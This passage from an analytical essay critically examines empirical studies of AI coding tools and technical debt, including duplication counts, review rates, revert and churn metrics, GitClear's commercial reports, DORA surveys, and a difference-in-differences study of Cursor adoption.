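The two studies looked for different kinds of duplication. Mao and colleagues used jscpd, which finds matching stretches of text, so it would catch a pasted copy of `nights` but miss `stay_length`. People often duplicate code by copying and pasting it, whereas a language model usually writes it out anew. Textual duplication would be low if agents mostly produce functional clones, as Huang and colleagues believe, but also if AI-written code repeats less, and jscpd can't distinguish the two.

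Mao and colleagues interpret the repeated text in human files as a sign of systematic reuse, such as shared utilities and templates. That seems too generous, because jscpd counts code that appears twice, and a programmer who reuses a utility by calling it adds only one short line. This evidence suggests that human authors also contribute plenty of duplication, though of a kind that a simple tool can find.

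One result in the earlier version of the paper agrees with Huang and colleagues, but only when clones are counted per file. AI files averaged 0.68 separate clones and human files 0.53, but the AI files were also a third longer. Per thousand lines, AI code had about 2.6 clones and human code about 2.8.

The sample is also weak evidence about agents, because most of its AI code came from general-purpose chat models. Mao and colleagues identified AI code through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". A chat model given only what a user pastes in cannot find the project's existing helper functions, whereas an agent can search for them. In hand checks of 100 files that the filters had marked as AI-generated, 85 to 88 were labeled correctly. The human group may also contain AI code that nobody labeled.

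The duplication figures combine all programming languages, but other results in the study vary a great deal by language. In C++, the average human-written class depended on 4.60 other classes and the average AI-written class on 1.22. The figures were much closer in Java (5.00 and 4.29) and Python (2.10 and 1.94). Differences in security warnings also varied by language. Duplication may well vary too, and since Huang and colleagues studied only Python, neither paper establishes how AI-written and human-written code compare on duplication in C++ or Java. LeadDev reports an 81% rise in duplication in GitClear's commercial records, but that figure describes change over time, so it doesn't answer the question either.

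### Whether reviewers noticed

Huang and colleagues also make a claim about reviewers, which is the weaker half of their paper. They used a language model to classify the emotions in human comments on the 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agent pull requests scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, while comments on human pull requests scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They conclude that reviewers relax because agent code looks plausible and usually works, so duplication builds up unnoticed. They suggest that training models on human preferences may make the code look plausible, but they did not test this.

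The tone of a comment is poor evidence of what the reviewer noticed. A reviewer who writes "We already have `nights()`, please call that" has found the clone, though the comment is neutral in tone. "Great, thanks!" is joyful, but the reviewer may not have looked for a clone at all. People may also be less inclined to get angry at a program than at a colleague. The classifier was trained on general English, and Huang and colleagues accept that it may misread technical discussion.

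More importantly, the paper doesn't test whether reviewers were friendly about the redundant pull requests in particular, because the redundancy scores come from crewAI alone and the emotions from all the Python repositories. To show that duplication went unnoticed, someone would have to confirm a set of functional clones by hand, read the reviews of the pull requests that introduced them, and count how many of those pull requests the projects merged without anyone mentioning the original function.

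A better reason to think that reviewers miss clones is that many pull requests get no human comment at all. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), open-source projects close most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. About two-thirds of AI-assisted pull requests (67.5%) come from contributors who don't own the code they are changing, and projects approve these contributors' work faster and with less scrutiny than work by core members. These contributors are probably the least likely to know that a helper already exists.

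Companies show a similar pattern. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried a label marking them as AI-authored. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated review took over much of the work:

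| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

An analysis of tone would cover about a fifth of this company's recent pull requests. When a reviewer approves without comment, the record doesn't show whether they read every line.

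People were reviewing a smaller share of all pull requests, and the decline does not seem to come from special leniency toward AI code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-labeled ones were as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar evidence from open-source AI projects. Human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for AI pull requests than for others, but the gap vanished after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive accounts caused it.

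### What a flat revert rate can show

The company met its output target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He et al. attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to the AI tools themselves. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

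The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They caution that the merge rate means less once review becomes lenient or automatic, because the standard for merging has changed. They put more weight on reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change. If weaker review had let much more broken code through, reverts should have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly.

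That is evidence against the fear that agents raise output by shipping broken code. Developers usually revert a change quickly if it crashes the product or blocks other developers, so a company that had doubled its output with many such changes would have seen a surge in reverts. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality.

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and finds it easier to undo that change than to repair it. Latent defects don't add to the revert rate because nobody has noticed them yet. A functional clone is even less likely to cause a revert, because it works. In the hotel example, a developer who discovers the tax error would correct `stay_length` or replace it with a call to `nights`, because reverting the original pull request would remove the city tax altogether.

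A team's revert rate can stay the same while more defects remain in its code. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests a month, 5% of them are defective, and it reverts 40% of the defective ones. It reverts two, a rate of 2%, and three defective pull requests remain. If the team later merges 200 a month, 8% are defective, and it catches and reverts only a quarter of those, it reverts four. The revert rate is still 2%, but 12 defective pull requests now remain each month, four times as many as before.

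No data from the company show that this happened there. But reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 at the level of AI use reached in April 2026. Their share fell because total pull requests rose faster, by a factor of 1.8. The measure also does not link reverts to the changes they undo. He and colleagues report that pull requests with the AI label were less likely to be reverts, but this does not mean they were reverted less often.

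The increase in bug fixes is harder to interpret. Pull requests that fix bugs grew by a factor of 2.6 per developer, more than pull requests overall. The extra fixes could address old bugs that the team never had time for or new ones in AI-written code. He and colleagues could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker, but they checked whether developers open more bug fixes in the same repository soon after an AI-labeled pull request. Bug fixes rose by about five percentage points within a week, but new features rose by nearly as much. The difference between the two increases was 0.3 points after 7 days and 0.6 after 14, neither distinguishable from zero. These developers were therefore more active in general, with no sign that they were fixing the agent's mistakes.

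Latent defects can take more than two weeks to surface, and the one in the hotel example took months. Mao and colleagues followed AI-assisted commits for longer. After 7 days these commits differed little from human ones, but by 30 and 90 days developers had changed the AI-assisted code more often than the human code and were slightly more likely to have committed a fix to it. A subset of commits accounted for most of this extra work. Later edits are not always repairs, and most of this code came from chat models rather than agents. Even so, the timing suggests that a 14-day check, like the one He and colleagues ran, could miss much of the difference.

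## Churn, copying and refactoring in commercial code records

Company records that cover several years can show changes too slow for a 14-day check to detect. GitClear, which sells software that measures programmers' work from their projects' version histories, has published a series of reports based on those records since 2024. Most of the reports count all code changed in a given year, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They are therefore better evidence of how software changed while AI tools spread than of what the tools caused.

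### How GitClear classifies a changed line

Most tools that read version histories record only additions and deletions. Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, describe a finer system, which ignores trivial changes such as altered spacing and sorts the rest into six categories:

- An added line is new and distinct.
- A deleted line disappears and does not return for at least two weeks.
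- An updated line is an existing one that a developer alters by about three words or fewer.
- A moved line goes from one place to another file or function with no change except to its leading spaces.
- A copied line appears identically in several files or functions within one commit, which is a single saved batch of changes.
- A find-and-replace line is one of at least three where the developer swaps the same piece of text.

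Suppose a developer commits ten changed lines to a shop's billing program:

| Lines | What the developer does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Writes a three-line function, `late_fee` | Added |
| 4–5 | Puts `total = round(total, 2)` into two functions | Copied |
| 6–7 | Cuts a two-line date function from `billing.py` and pastes it into `dates.py` | Moved |
| 8 | Changes `TAX = 0.19` to `TAX = 0.20` | Updated |
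| 9–10 | Removes two lines that printed debugging messages | Deleted |

The commit is 30% added, 20% copied, 20% moved, 10% updated and 20% deleted. Churn is a separate measure that overlaps with these categories. GitClear defines it as the share of changed lines that developers revert or substantially revise within two weeks of pushing them to the shared repository. If the developer rewrites the last line of `late_fee` eight days later because the fee should have had an upper limit, one of the ten changed lines has churned, so churn is 10%. If nobody notices the missing limit until the third week, churn is zero.

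So churn rises when developers write more faulty code, but also when they correct it sooner. Suppose two teams each change 100 lines, of which ten are faulty. One team repairs eight within two weeks and the other repairs two. The first team has 8% churn and two faulty lines left, while the second has 2% churn and eight left. In the earlier model's terms, churn combines inflow with early removal, so an increase is bad news only if it isn't simply the result of developers catching more of their faults early.

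### Moved and copied lines as proxies

As a product grows, programmers traditionally move existing code into shared modules that new features can call. GitClear therefore treats the share of moved lines in the record as a sign of refactoring and reuse.

Much refactoring moves no lines, however. A maintainer who replaced the second centering routine in seaborn with a call to the first would delete about 200 lines, add a few and move none. Conversely, splitting a long file in two moves many lines without removing any duplication. If an agent moves a function by rewriting it in the new location and changes the wording of its lines, GitClear's software would presumably record deletions and additions, whereas it would have counted a person's cut and paste as a move. This difference could explain part of any fall in moved lines.

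The copied category covers only repetition within one commit, so even an exact copy of a function from an earlier commit counts as added lines. GitClear's copied share therefore misses the failure that Ma and colleagues studied in their benchmark. Harding and Kloster suspect that the true amount of copying is about double what they measure. They also include test code, which tends to be repetitive, and acknowledge that this probably affects the measured level.

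### The figures from 2020 to 2025

The 2024 report covers 153 million changed lines, about two-thirds from private companies and one-third from open-source projects. GitClear's slide deck *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code With AI* (October 2025) compares 2022 with 2025.

| Report and year of the code | Moved | Copied | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 report: 2020 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 2024 report: 2021 | 24.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
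| 2024 report: 2022 | 20.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 2024 report: 2023 | 16.9% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| 2025 slides: 2022 | 20.6% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 slides: 2025 | 6.9% | 16.9% | 5.1% |

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) reports that copied lines outnumbered moved lines in 2024 for the first time in the company's records. Bowley notes in *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* that the moved share fell below 10% that year, and Maric (2026) puts the copied share at 12.3%.

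Churn has been less steady. Harding and Kloster predicted that it would reach 7.1% in 2024, double its 2021 level. They got this number by asking an OpenAI model to fit a quadratic curve to the 2022 and 2023 values. Two points don't determine a quadratic, and 7.1% is what a straight line through them gives. In the October 2025 slides, churn is 5.1%, below even the 2023 value in the first report. The 2022 value also changed from 4.0% to 3.3% without explanation, so it isn't safe to compare the two reports. Within the slides, churn rose by about half in three years.

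Harding and Kloster link the rise to AI by citing a correlation of 0.98 between churn and the use of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The correlation uses only four data points, one per year, and the Copilot figures are rough guesses from surveys and GitHub's announcements: zero in 2020 and 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Almost anything that grew over those years would correlate strongly with churn.

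If the same guesses about Copilot use are right, Copilot can't explain the whole decline in moved lines. The moved share fell by 4.3 percentage points in 2022, more than the 3.6 points it fell in 2023, when Copilot use was supposedly at least three times as high. If 10% of developers used Copilot in 2022, wrote a typical amount of code and never moved a line, the share would have dropped by only about 2.5 points. A change in the sample may have contributed, because the number of repositories rose by 54% that year, from 643 to 993, while the number of developers rose by only 5%.

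Shares can also exaggerate a decline, since the moved share falls whenever other kinds of change grow. Harding and Kloster's raw counts show about 9.04 million moved lines in both 2021 and 2023. The number of developers grew over that period, so moved lines per developer fell 19%, from 515 to 417, while the share fell 32%. In 2020, there were 453 moved lines per developer. The evidence for a real increase in copying is stronger, because copied lines per developer rose from 150 in 2020 to 258 in 2023.

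Developers do not seem to have stopped deleting code. Based on the shares in the October 2025 slides, they deleted about 39 lines for every 100 they added or copied in 2022, and about 35 in 2025. This decline is small compared with the two-thirds fall in the share of moved lines, although a deleted line may be part of an abandoned feature as easily as a repaired fault.

### The 2026 report on 623 million changes

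In June 2026, GitClear published a new analysis with GitKraken, which makes tools for managing code repositories. It covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Moved lines | −70% |
| Duplicate blocks | Five or more consecutive meaningful lines that repeat | +81% |
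| Error masking | Constructs that suppress errors from unexpected input | +47% |
| Legacy refactoring | Updates or removals of code untouched for more than 12 months | −74% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |

The South African news site ITWeb gives the same figures for the first three. LeadDev describes the baseline for duplication and refactoring as pre-AI, but the data begin in 2023. Harding and Kloster estimate that nearly a third of developers already used AI assistants that year. If AI caused the changes, a comparison starting in 2023 would miss the earliest part of them.

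Error masking is the measure most directly linked to latent defects. It counts blocks that catch errors, unfinished placeholder functions, and operators such as the `?.` in `guest?.address`, which returns nothing when `guest` is missing instead of raising an error. It should pick up code like the broad `except` in the seaborn patch. But a program that calls an unreliable payment service needs error handling, so a higher density of such blocks could include more useful ones. Harding says maintainers will have to work out which blocks are there for a reason and which an AI added for convenience.

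AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of all commits in the study. If they were of normal size and contained no moved lines, moved lines would have fallen by about 25%, not 70%. AI could account for the whole decline only if the researchers missed many AI-assisted commits, or if AI-assisted commits were far larger than others. Both are plausible. If neither is true, people also moved much less code in the commits they wrote without AI.

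The fall in legacy refactoring could mean that debt is being removed more slowly, because old debt sits in old code, but it too may partly be an effect of measuring shares. Harding and Kloster had reported a similar decline for 2023, when code more than a month old dropped from 25.5% to 19.4% of all revised lines. Yet their raw counts come to about 24 such lines per developer in both 2022 and 2023. Developers revised as much old code as before, and its share fell because they revised many more lines of recent code. New projects could lower the legacy refactoring share further, since a project in its first year has no code that has been untouched for 12 months.

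The 81% increase in duplicate blocks between 2023 and 2026 is hard to reconcile with GitClear's earlier claims. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) reported an eightfold rise during 2024, to ten times the level of two years before, while GitClear's own page for that report advertises four times more cloning. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026), an article on an MIT website, repeats the eightfold figure. If duplication had been eight times its 2023 level in 2024, it would have fallen by more than three-quarters by 2026. A change in the measure or the sample is more likely, and the 81% figure is safer to cite.

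Some of these trends may be leveling off. Harding told LeadDev he was encouraged that duplication had grown less than before and churn had grown only a little, but he was more worried about the neglect of old code. Even if developers are no longer adding duplicated code at an increasing rate, the total can still grow if they don't remove it.

### Comparing heavy and light users of AI

*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), a GitClear study published in January 2026, measured AI use directly. It used data from the makers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code to sort 2,172 developer-weeks from commercial teams between September and December 2025 by how much AI each developer used. The study measures output in "Diff Delta", GitClear's score for substantial code changes that last. The bottom row of the table shows churned lines divided by that score.

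| Average per week | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 100 Diff Delta | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |

Regular users in the study had nine times the churn of non-users but only about four times the output, so their churn per unit of output was about 2.2 times as high, as Harding's table shows. Power users had about 19 times the churn and 14 times the output, a rate about 1.4 times as high, though Harding warns that this group was small. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* summarizes the study by saying that heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code and 9 times as much churn. This summary can make churn seem to have grown roughly in line with output, because it pairs the regular users' churn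 with a range of output that goes up to ten times.

Churn per line could still be about the same, because Diff Delta is not a count of lines. Suppose a non-user writes 200 lines a week and nine of them churn, a rate of 4.5%. A regular user with 87 churned lines would have the same rate after writing about 1,930 lines, nearly ten times as many. If the regular user wrote 840 lines, 4.2 times as many as the non-user, the rate would be 10.4%. For the rates to be equal, regular users would therefore have to write more than twice as many lines as non-users for each unit of lasting change. This might happen if AI-written code is wordy, but the study's output figures don't establish that it does.

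Harding's interpretation of churn has also changed. In 2024, he and Kloster said that churned code was best understood as incomplete or erroneous when its author committed it. The 2026 study labels churn "refactoring" and suggests that senior developers use it to polish AI-written boilerplate before review. It also cites research in which churn had several causes, including indecisive product planning. The newer interpretation is reasonable, but it seems to conflict with the later report that refactoring had fallen by 70%. The 2026 study uses "refactoring" to mean repeated revision of new code, while the later report uses it to mean moved lines.

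Regular AI users copied 4.1 times as many lines as non-users, almost exactly in proportion to their output. If AI were the main cause of the long rise in copying, heavy users would probably copy more per unit of output than people who avoid it. Harding's explanation is that heavy users are mostly senior developers, who know the cost of duplicated code and remove it. He predicted that copying would increase among moderate users during 2026 as less experienced developers took up AI. GitKraken's companion article, *The AI Multiplier Effect*, says the study did not measure experience directly, so his explanation remains a guess. Another possibility is that copying rose for reasons that affected everyone.

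Little of the difference in output seems to come from AI. Harding compared regular users' output with their own output in the same weeks of 2024 and found an increase of about 25%, far less than the fourfold gap between them and non-users. LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026) gives 12% for Diff Delta alone. The people who adopted AI already produced a great deal, and many probably worked at startups, where GitClear finds that the median developer produces 89% more durable code than in a large enterprise. Startups also change direction often, which can increase churn. Neither the fourfold difference in output nor the ninefold difference in churn is therefore a good estimate of AI's effect on a given developer.

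### GitClear's interest and its replies

GitClear sells tools for measuring code quality, so it benefits when managers worry about it. Its *Code quality metrics based on 2024 breakthrough AI research* offers new customers the statistics used in its studies. In a note suggesting ways to frame its 2025 report, GitClear (2025) proposed "The year that copy/paste won." In the same note, GitClear says Google found 8% more defects for every 25% increase in AI adoption, while Harding's 2026 study gives the figure as roughly 15%. LeadDev and ITWeb report Google's figure as a 7.2% decrease in delivery stability, which is not a count of defects.

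Harding has responded to the charge of bias. He writes that most research on AI has funding from parties who want a rosy or a grim result, that GitClear's findings had so far pleased skeptics more than enthusiasts, and that the company reports benefits when it finds them. It did so in the January 2026 study, which found more tests and proportionally less review time among AI users. He says the company's main incentive is to promote continued measurement. This is also its commercial interest, and both good and bad news about AI can serve it. The 2024 report helpfully includes raw counts and database queries, although outsiders cannot inspect the private code behind them.

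The lack of a control group is a more serious problem than the company's motives. Bowley points out that large layoffs in the technology industry coincided with the decline in moved lines. A team that loses experienced people may postpone refactoring whether or not it uses AI. The sample also grew from 497 repositories in 2020 to 1,294 in 2023, so some of the trend may come from different companies joining. A comparison like the one in the Carnegie Mellon study of the Cursor code editor, which Bowley summarizes in *AI Is still making code worse*, would deal with these problems better.

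Harding concedes that everything GitClear published before January 2026 consisted of long-term correlations, and he presents measuring AI use directly as the remedy. Direct measurement identifies who uses AI, and comparing developers with their own past work also deals with the changing sample, at least for output. But developers still chose how much AI to use, so heavy users may have had more urgent projects in the weeks when they used it most.

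### Google's surveys of delivery stability

Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) team studies the question by surveying people who build software. Its measures of software delivery include the share of releases that cause a failure and the time a team needs to recover. These are closer than churn to measuring the damage a latent defect does when it surfaces.

The 2024 survey had about 39,000 respondents, according to Maric. ITWeb reports that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% decrease in throughput, roughly how fast teams deliver changes, and a 7.2% decrease in stability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. GitClear's research list gives the estimated effect of AI on instability in the 2025 survey as 0.1, compared with 0.17 for individual effectiveness, the largest effect in the study. In 2026, DORA published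 an analysis of the returns on AI investment that again linked AI use to instability, according to LeadDev.

The repetition strengthens the finding somewhat, because teams had a year to improve their use of AI and became faster without becoming more stable. The finding also partly supports a January 2024 forecast by Harding and Kloster that rising churn should lead to a higher failure rate in that year's DORA report. But they expected failures to rise over time, whereas DORA found differences associated with AI adoption. The surveys also can't establish cause, because managers who push hard for speed may adopt AI early and also release changes with less care.

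DORA's result seems to conflict with the flat revert rate that He and colleagues found, but a team can fix a failed release without reverting anything, and one company may differ from the average. Like the revert rate, delivery stability doesn't capture debt that hasn't caused problems yet. It also counts failures that leave no debt, such as a release that breaks and is properly fixed the same afternoon.

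## Code quality and speed after projects adopt Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, provide the control group that most of GitClear's figures lack. They followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and 1,380 similar ones that did not, from January 2024 to August 2025. The adopters wrote far more code for a month or two and then returned to their usual pace, but their code stayed more complex and kept drawing more warnings from a static-analysis tool. (Hao He also led the company study of doubled pull requests, which is separate work.)

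### How difference-in-differences works

A direct comparison of adopters with non-adopters is misleading because different kinds of people adopt new tools. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) cites a two-year study of a large IT organization in which users of GitHub Copilot had been more active than non-users even before the tool arrived. Comparing adopters with their own past is also misleading, because most active projects grow anyway. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. As a made-up example, suppose a tool counts these warnings:

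| Average warnings per project | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 200 | 312 |
| Non-adopters | 100 | 120 |

Warnings in the non-adopters' code grew by 20%. At the same rate, the adopters' warnings would have grown from 200 to 240. They grew to 312, which is 30% more than 240, so the estimated effect is a 30% increase. The adopters' higher starting point doesn't matter, because the method compares only growth.

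The estimate is valid only if adopters would have grown like the other projects without Cursor, which nobody can observe. If a team installed Cursor because it was about to start a big rewrite, its code would have grown faster anyway, and the estimate would wrongly include that growth in Cursor's effect. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. In this study, the trends were similar on all five outcomes.

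Projects adopted Cursor in different months, which complicates the calculation. He and colleagues fit a statistical model only to months without Cursor, meaning every month for non-adopters and the months before adoption for adopters. The model includes a usual level for each project and a shift for each calendar month, and it adjusts for lines of code, age, contributors, stars and new issues. It then predicts the values for each adopter's later months without Cursor, like the 240 in the example. The effect is the average difference between the predicted and actual values.

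### How the study found adopters and their matches

Developers can store instructions for Cursor in a project file such as `.cursorrules`. He et al. searched GitHub for these files and used the first commit that touched one as the project's adoption date. They found 3,306 projects with such files and kept the 806 with at least ten stars, to screen out toy projects and spam. Most of the 806 adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They tend to be small, with a median of three contributors and 209 commits, and more than half use mainly TypeScript or JavaScript.

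To find comparable projects, the researchers estimated how likely each project on GitHub was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its earlier history. Two projects with the same number of pull requests in July could get different estimates if one was growing and the other shrinking. The researchers then matched each adopter with the three non-adopters that had the closest estimates and the same main programming language.

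The match is imperfect. At adoption, the adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests, compared with 266 for their matches, and were about six months younger. These gaps are small relative to the variation among projects, and the method allows for different starting levels, but the adopters may also have differed in ways that affect growth. The main estimates use 801 adopters and 1,172 non-adopters, slightly fewer than the headline numbers.

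### A burst of code and a lasting rise in complexity

The study measures quality with SonarQube, a widely used static-analysis tool. SonarQube counts warnings about reliability, maintainability and security, and the share of lines in duplicated blocks. It also calculates cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. Each `if` or loop adds a point, plus another point for every level at which it sits inside other branches or loops. This function scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6:

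```python
def receipt(guest):
    if guest:
        if guest.booking:
            if guest.booking.paid:
                send(guest)
```

This one does the same thing and scores 3:

```python
def receipt(guest):
    if not guest: return
    if not guest.booking: return
    if not guest.booking.paid: return
    send(guest)
```

Cyclomatic complexity is 4 for both because it ignores nesting. The study adds up cognitive complexity over the whole codebase, so a project's score can rise either because its functions become harder to follow or because it has more of them.

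He and colleagues estimate these average effects over the months after adoption:

| Outcome | Effect of adoption | Standard error | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | 4.4 | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | 13.7 | Yes |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | 6.7 | Yes |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | 7.6 | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | 4.8 | No |

The gains were largest in the first month, when adopters added three to five times as many lines as the model predicted and made 55% more commits. In the second month they made 14.5% more commits, and after that neither lines added nor commits were significantly higher. The 28.6% average therefore does not represent a steady speed-up. The study averages logarithms over about 5.6 observed months per adopter, so one month at nearly four times the normal output, followed by ordinary months, would produce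 an average gain of about 27%.

Warnings and complexity stayed high for the six months that the researchers tracked, partly because they are totals for the whole codebase, whereas lines added are counted month by month. A single burst of code can keep those totals high until somebody cleans it up, even if the team's later code is as good as before. In terms of the earlier model, the pattern suggests a large early inflow and slow removal, and it could appear without any feedback.

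A sample of 195,010 warnings from the adopters shows what SonarQube objected to:

| New warnings per project per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Naming conventions | 12.2 | 33.5 |
| Leftovers such as unused variables and commented-out code | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Code complexity | 7.6 | 22.9 |
| Logic errors | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Error handling | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Security | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Outdated functions | 17.8 | 13.4 |

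Most of the increase was in maintainability problems, many of them minor. Warnings that might indicate latent defects rose much less, although security warnings doubled from a low level. This sample has no control group. SonarQube may also have deleted some resolved warnings from the earlier months, which would exaggerate the increases.

### More code or worse code

A second analysis in the paper tests how speed and quality affect each other over time. A simple correlation between complexity and the next month's output would not show that complexity slows a team down. A month of intense coding can both raise complexity and use up a team's planned features, so output could fall the next month even if complexity had no effect.

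He and colleagues therefore use a technique called the generalized method of moments. It takes a project's complexity two and three months back, predicts from it how complexity changes now, and uses only this predictable part to explain output. The reasoning is that this month's surprises can't have caused values from months ago. For the effect of complexity on speed, the model is roughly:

log(lines added next month) = ρ × log(lines added this month) + γ × log(complexity) + β × Cursor + other factors

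Here ρ measures how strongly busy months tend to follow busy months, β is the effect of adopting Cursor, and γ is the effect of complexity with the other factors held constant. Similar models test the effect of warnings and, in the reverse direction, the effect of speed on quality.

| Effect tested | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added on warnings | −0.000 | 0.015 |
| Lines added on complexity | −0.006 | 0.016 |
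| Complexity on next month's lines added | −0.718 | 0.098 |
| Warnings on next month's lines added | −0.588 | 0.092 |

The models in the first two rows help show whether adopters wrote worse code or just more of it. Codebase size is the main factor in both warnings and complexity. A codebase with 10% more code has about 8% more of each. After accounting for size, the models show no detectable effect of Cursor adoption on warnings, but a 9% increase in complexity. He et al. conclude that adopters may create no more quality problems than other projects that grow equally fast, except that their code is somewhat more complex.

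This 9% is hard to reconcile with the 41.6% in the main results. The paper attributes much of the larger increase to growth in the codebase, but it also lists lines of code among the factors its main model adjusts for, which should have removed the effect of growth. The 9% is an immediate effect that could build up over later months, but the published table omits the term that would show by how much. The discussion section gives another figure for complexity, about 25%, which appears in neither table. There is therefore better evidence that adopters' code became more complex for its size than there is for any particular estimate of the increase.

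*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) interprets the main results as a decline in quality per line, because warnings grew by 30% and lines by 28.6%. However, the 28.6% is the increase in lines added per month, not the growth of the codebase. The difference between the two percentages is also far too small to be meaningful, given the uncertainty in each.

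### How much debt slows later work

The other two models provide the most direct field evidence that technical debt slows later development. If complexity doubles while everything else in the model stays the same, the coefficient of −0.718 implies 39% fewer lines added in the next month. Doubling the warnings implies 33% fewer. (The paper's text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, which don't follow from its coefficients.) For the increases that the main analysis found after adoption, the reduction would be about 22% for complexity or 14% for warnings. These two reductions shouldn't be added, because complex code also triggers warnings.

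A reduction of that size is substantial but too small to explain why the initial gain disappeared. By the same models' estimates, Cursor adoption alone multiplies lines added by about 2.8. To cancel that increase, complexity would have to reach more than four times its starting level, or warnings about six times theirs. He et al. consider this unlikely and suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, grew frustrated on harder tasks and used it less.

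The drop in output may also be smaller than 22%. In the model for complexity, larger codebases are associated with more lines added (coefficient 0.869). If a project doubles in both size and complexity, the two effects roughly cancel out, assuming the model also measures size in logarithms. Only complexity beyond what the project's size predicts therefore slows it down. If Cursor adds 9% excess complexity, the next month's output falls by about 6%.

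The analysis is limited as evidence about AI-written code for two reasons. The coefficients come from adopters and non-adopters together, so they describe how much complexity slows development in general, whoever wrote the code. Lines added are also a poor measure of useful work. A maintainer who spends a month merging duplicate functions adds few lines, so the model would count the cleanup as a slowdown.

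He et al. describe their results as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which fast work creates debt and debt slows later work. The results are evidence that debt slows later work, but they don't show old debt producing new debt. A team that slows down and writes less code will probably also add less new debt. The cycle would reinforce itself if the slowdown led people to take more shortcuts or accept more agent code unread, but the study doesn't test for either. Its model of warnings includes a term for how strongly last month's warnings predict this month's, but the published table also omits that term, which would reflect the combined effect of old warnings being removed and old debt producing new debt.

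### Checks on the Cursor results

A Cursor file in a project shows that somebody tried the tool, but not how many people used it or for how long. He and colleagues repeated the analysis on 379 projects in which the people who edited the Cursor files had written at least 80% of the commits. Warnings and complexity increased more in these projects, as expected if Cursor caused the increases. The increases were also larger in months when somebody edited a Cursor file, and the speed gain did not fade in those months. This fits the suspicion that many adopters stopped using the tool. But people probably edit these files when they are busy with a project, so output would be higher in those months anyway.

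Projects that did not adopt Cursor also used AI, and Copilot suggestions and code pasted from ChatGPT usually leave no trace in a project. The study therefore compares Cursor with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, not with work done without AI. Among the adopters, 382 had files that might indicate another AI tool. Cursor's effects were somewhat stronger in the 419 adopters without such files, which suggests that other tools made its effects look smaller.

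Open-source projects also often become inactive, which could make any early gain appear to fade. When the researchers analyzed only months with at least ten commits, the effects were weaker but the main pattern remained.

The most serious challenge comes from the paper's own appendix, which reports results from another standard estimator, by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna. This estimator compares each month's new adopters separately with projects that had not yet adopted Cursor, and adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption. The results confirm the increase in lines added, but the changes in quality, −10.5% for warnings and −3.8% for complexity, are not significant.

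This estimator's quality results conflict with the main estimates, perhaps because the two methods adjust for different things. With the published errors, its 95% confidence interval extends only to about +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, while the intervals for the main estimates start at about +18% and +27%. He and colleagues suggest that the monthly groups are too small for this estimator to detect real effects, but that can't fully explain why the intervals don't overlap. They also advise caution about the quality results. The speed results don't have this conflict.

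The tools studied are also old. Cursor introduced its agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025. Projects that adopted Cursor after those dates showed the same pattern, with slightly weaker effects on quality, perhaps because the models were better or the adopters were different. We can infer little from these results about agents released in 2026.

### The follow-up on autonomous agents

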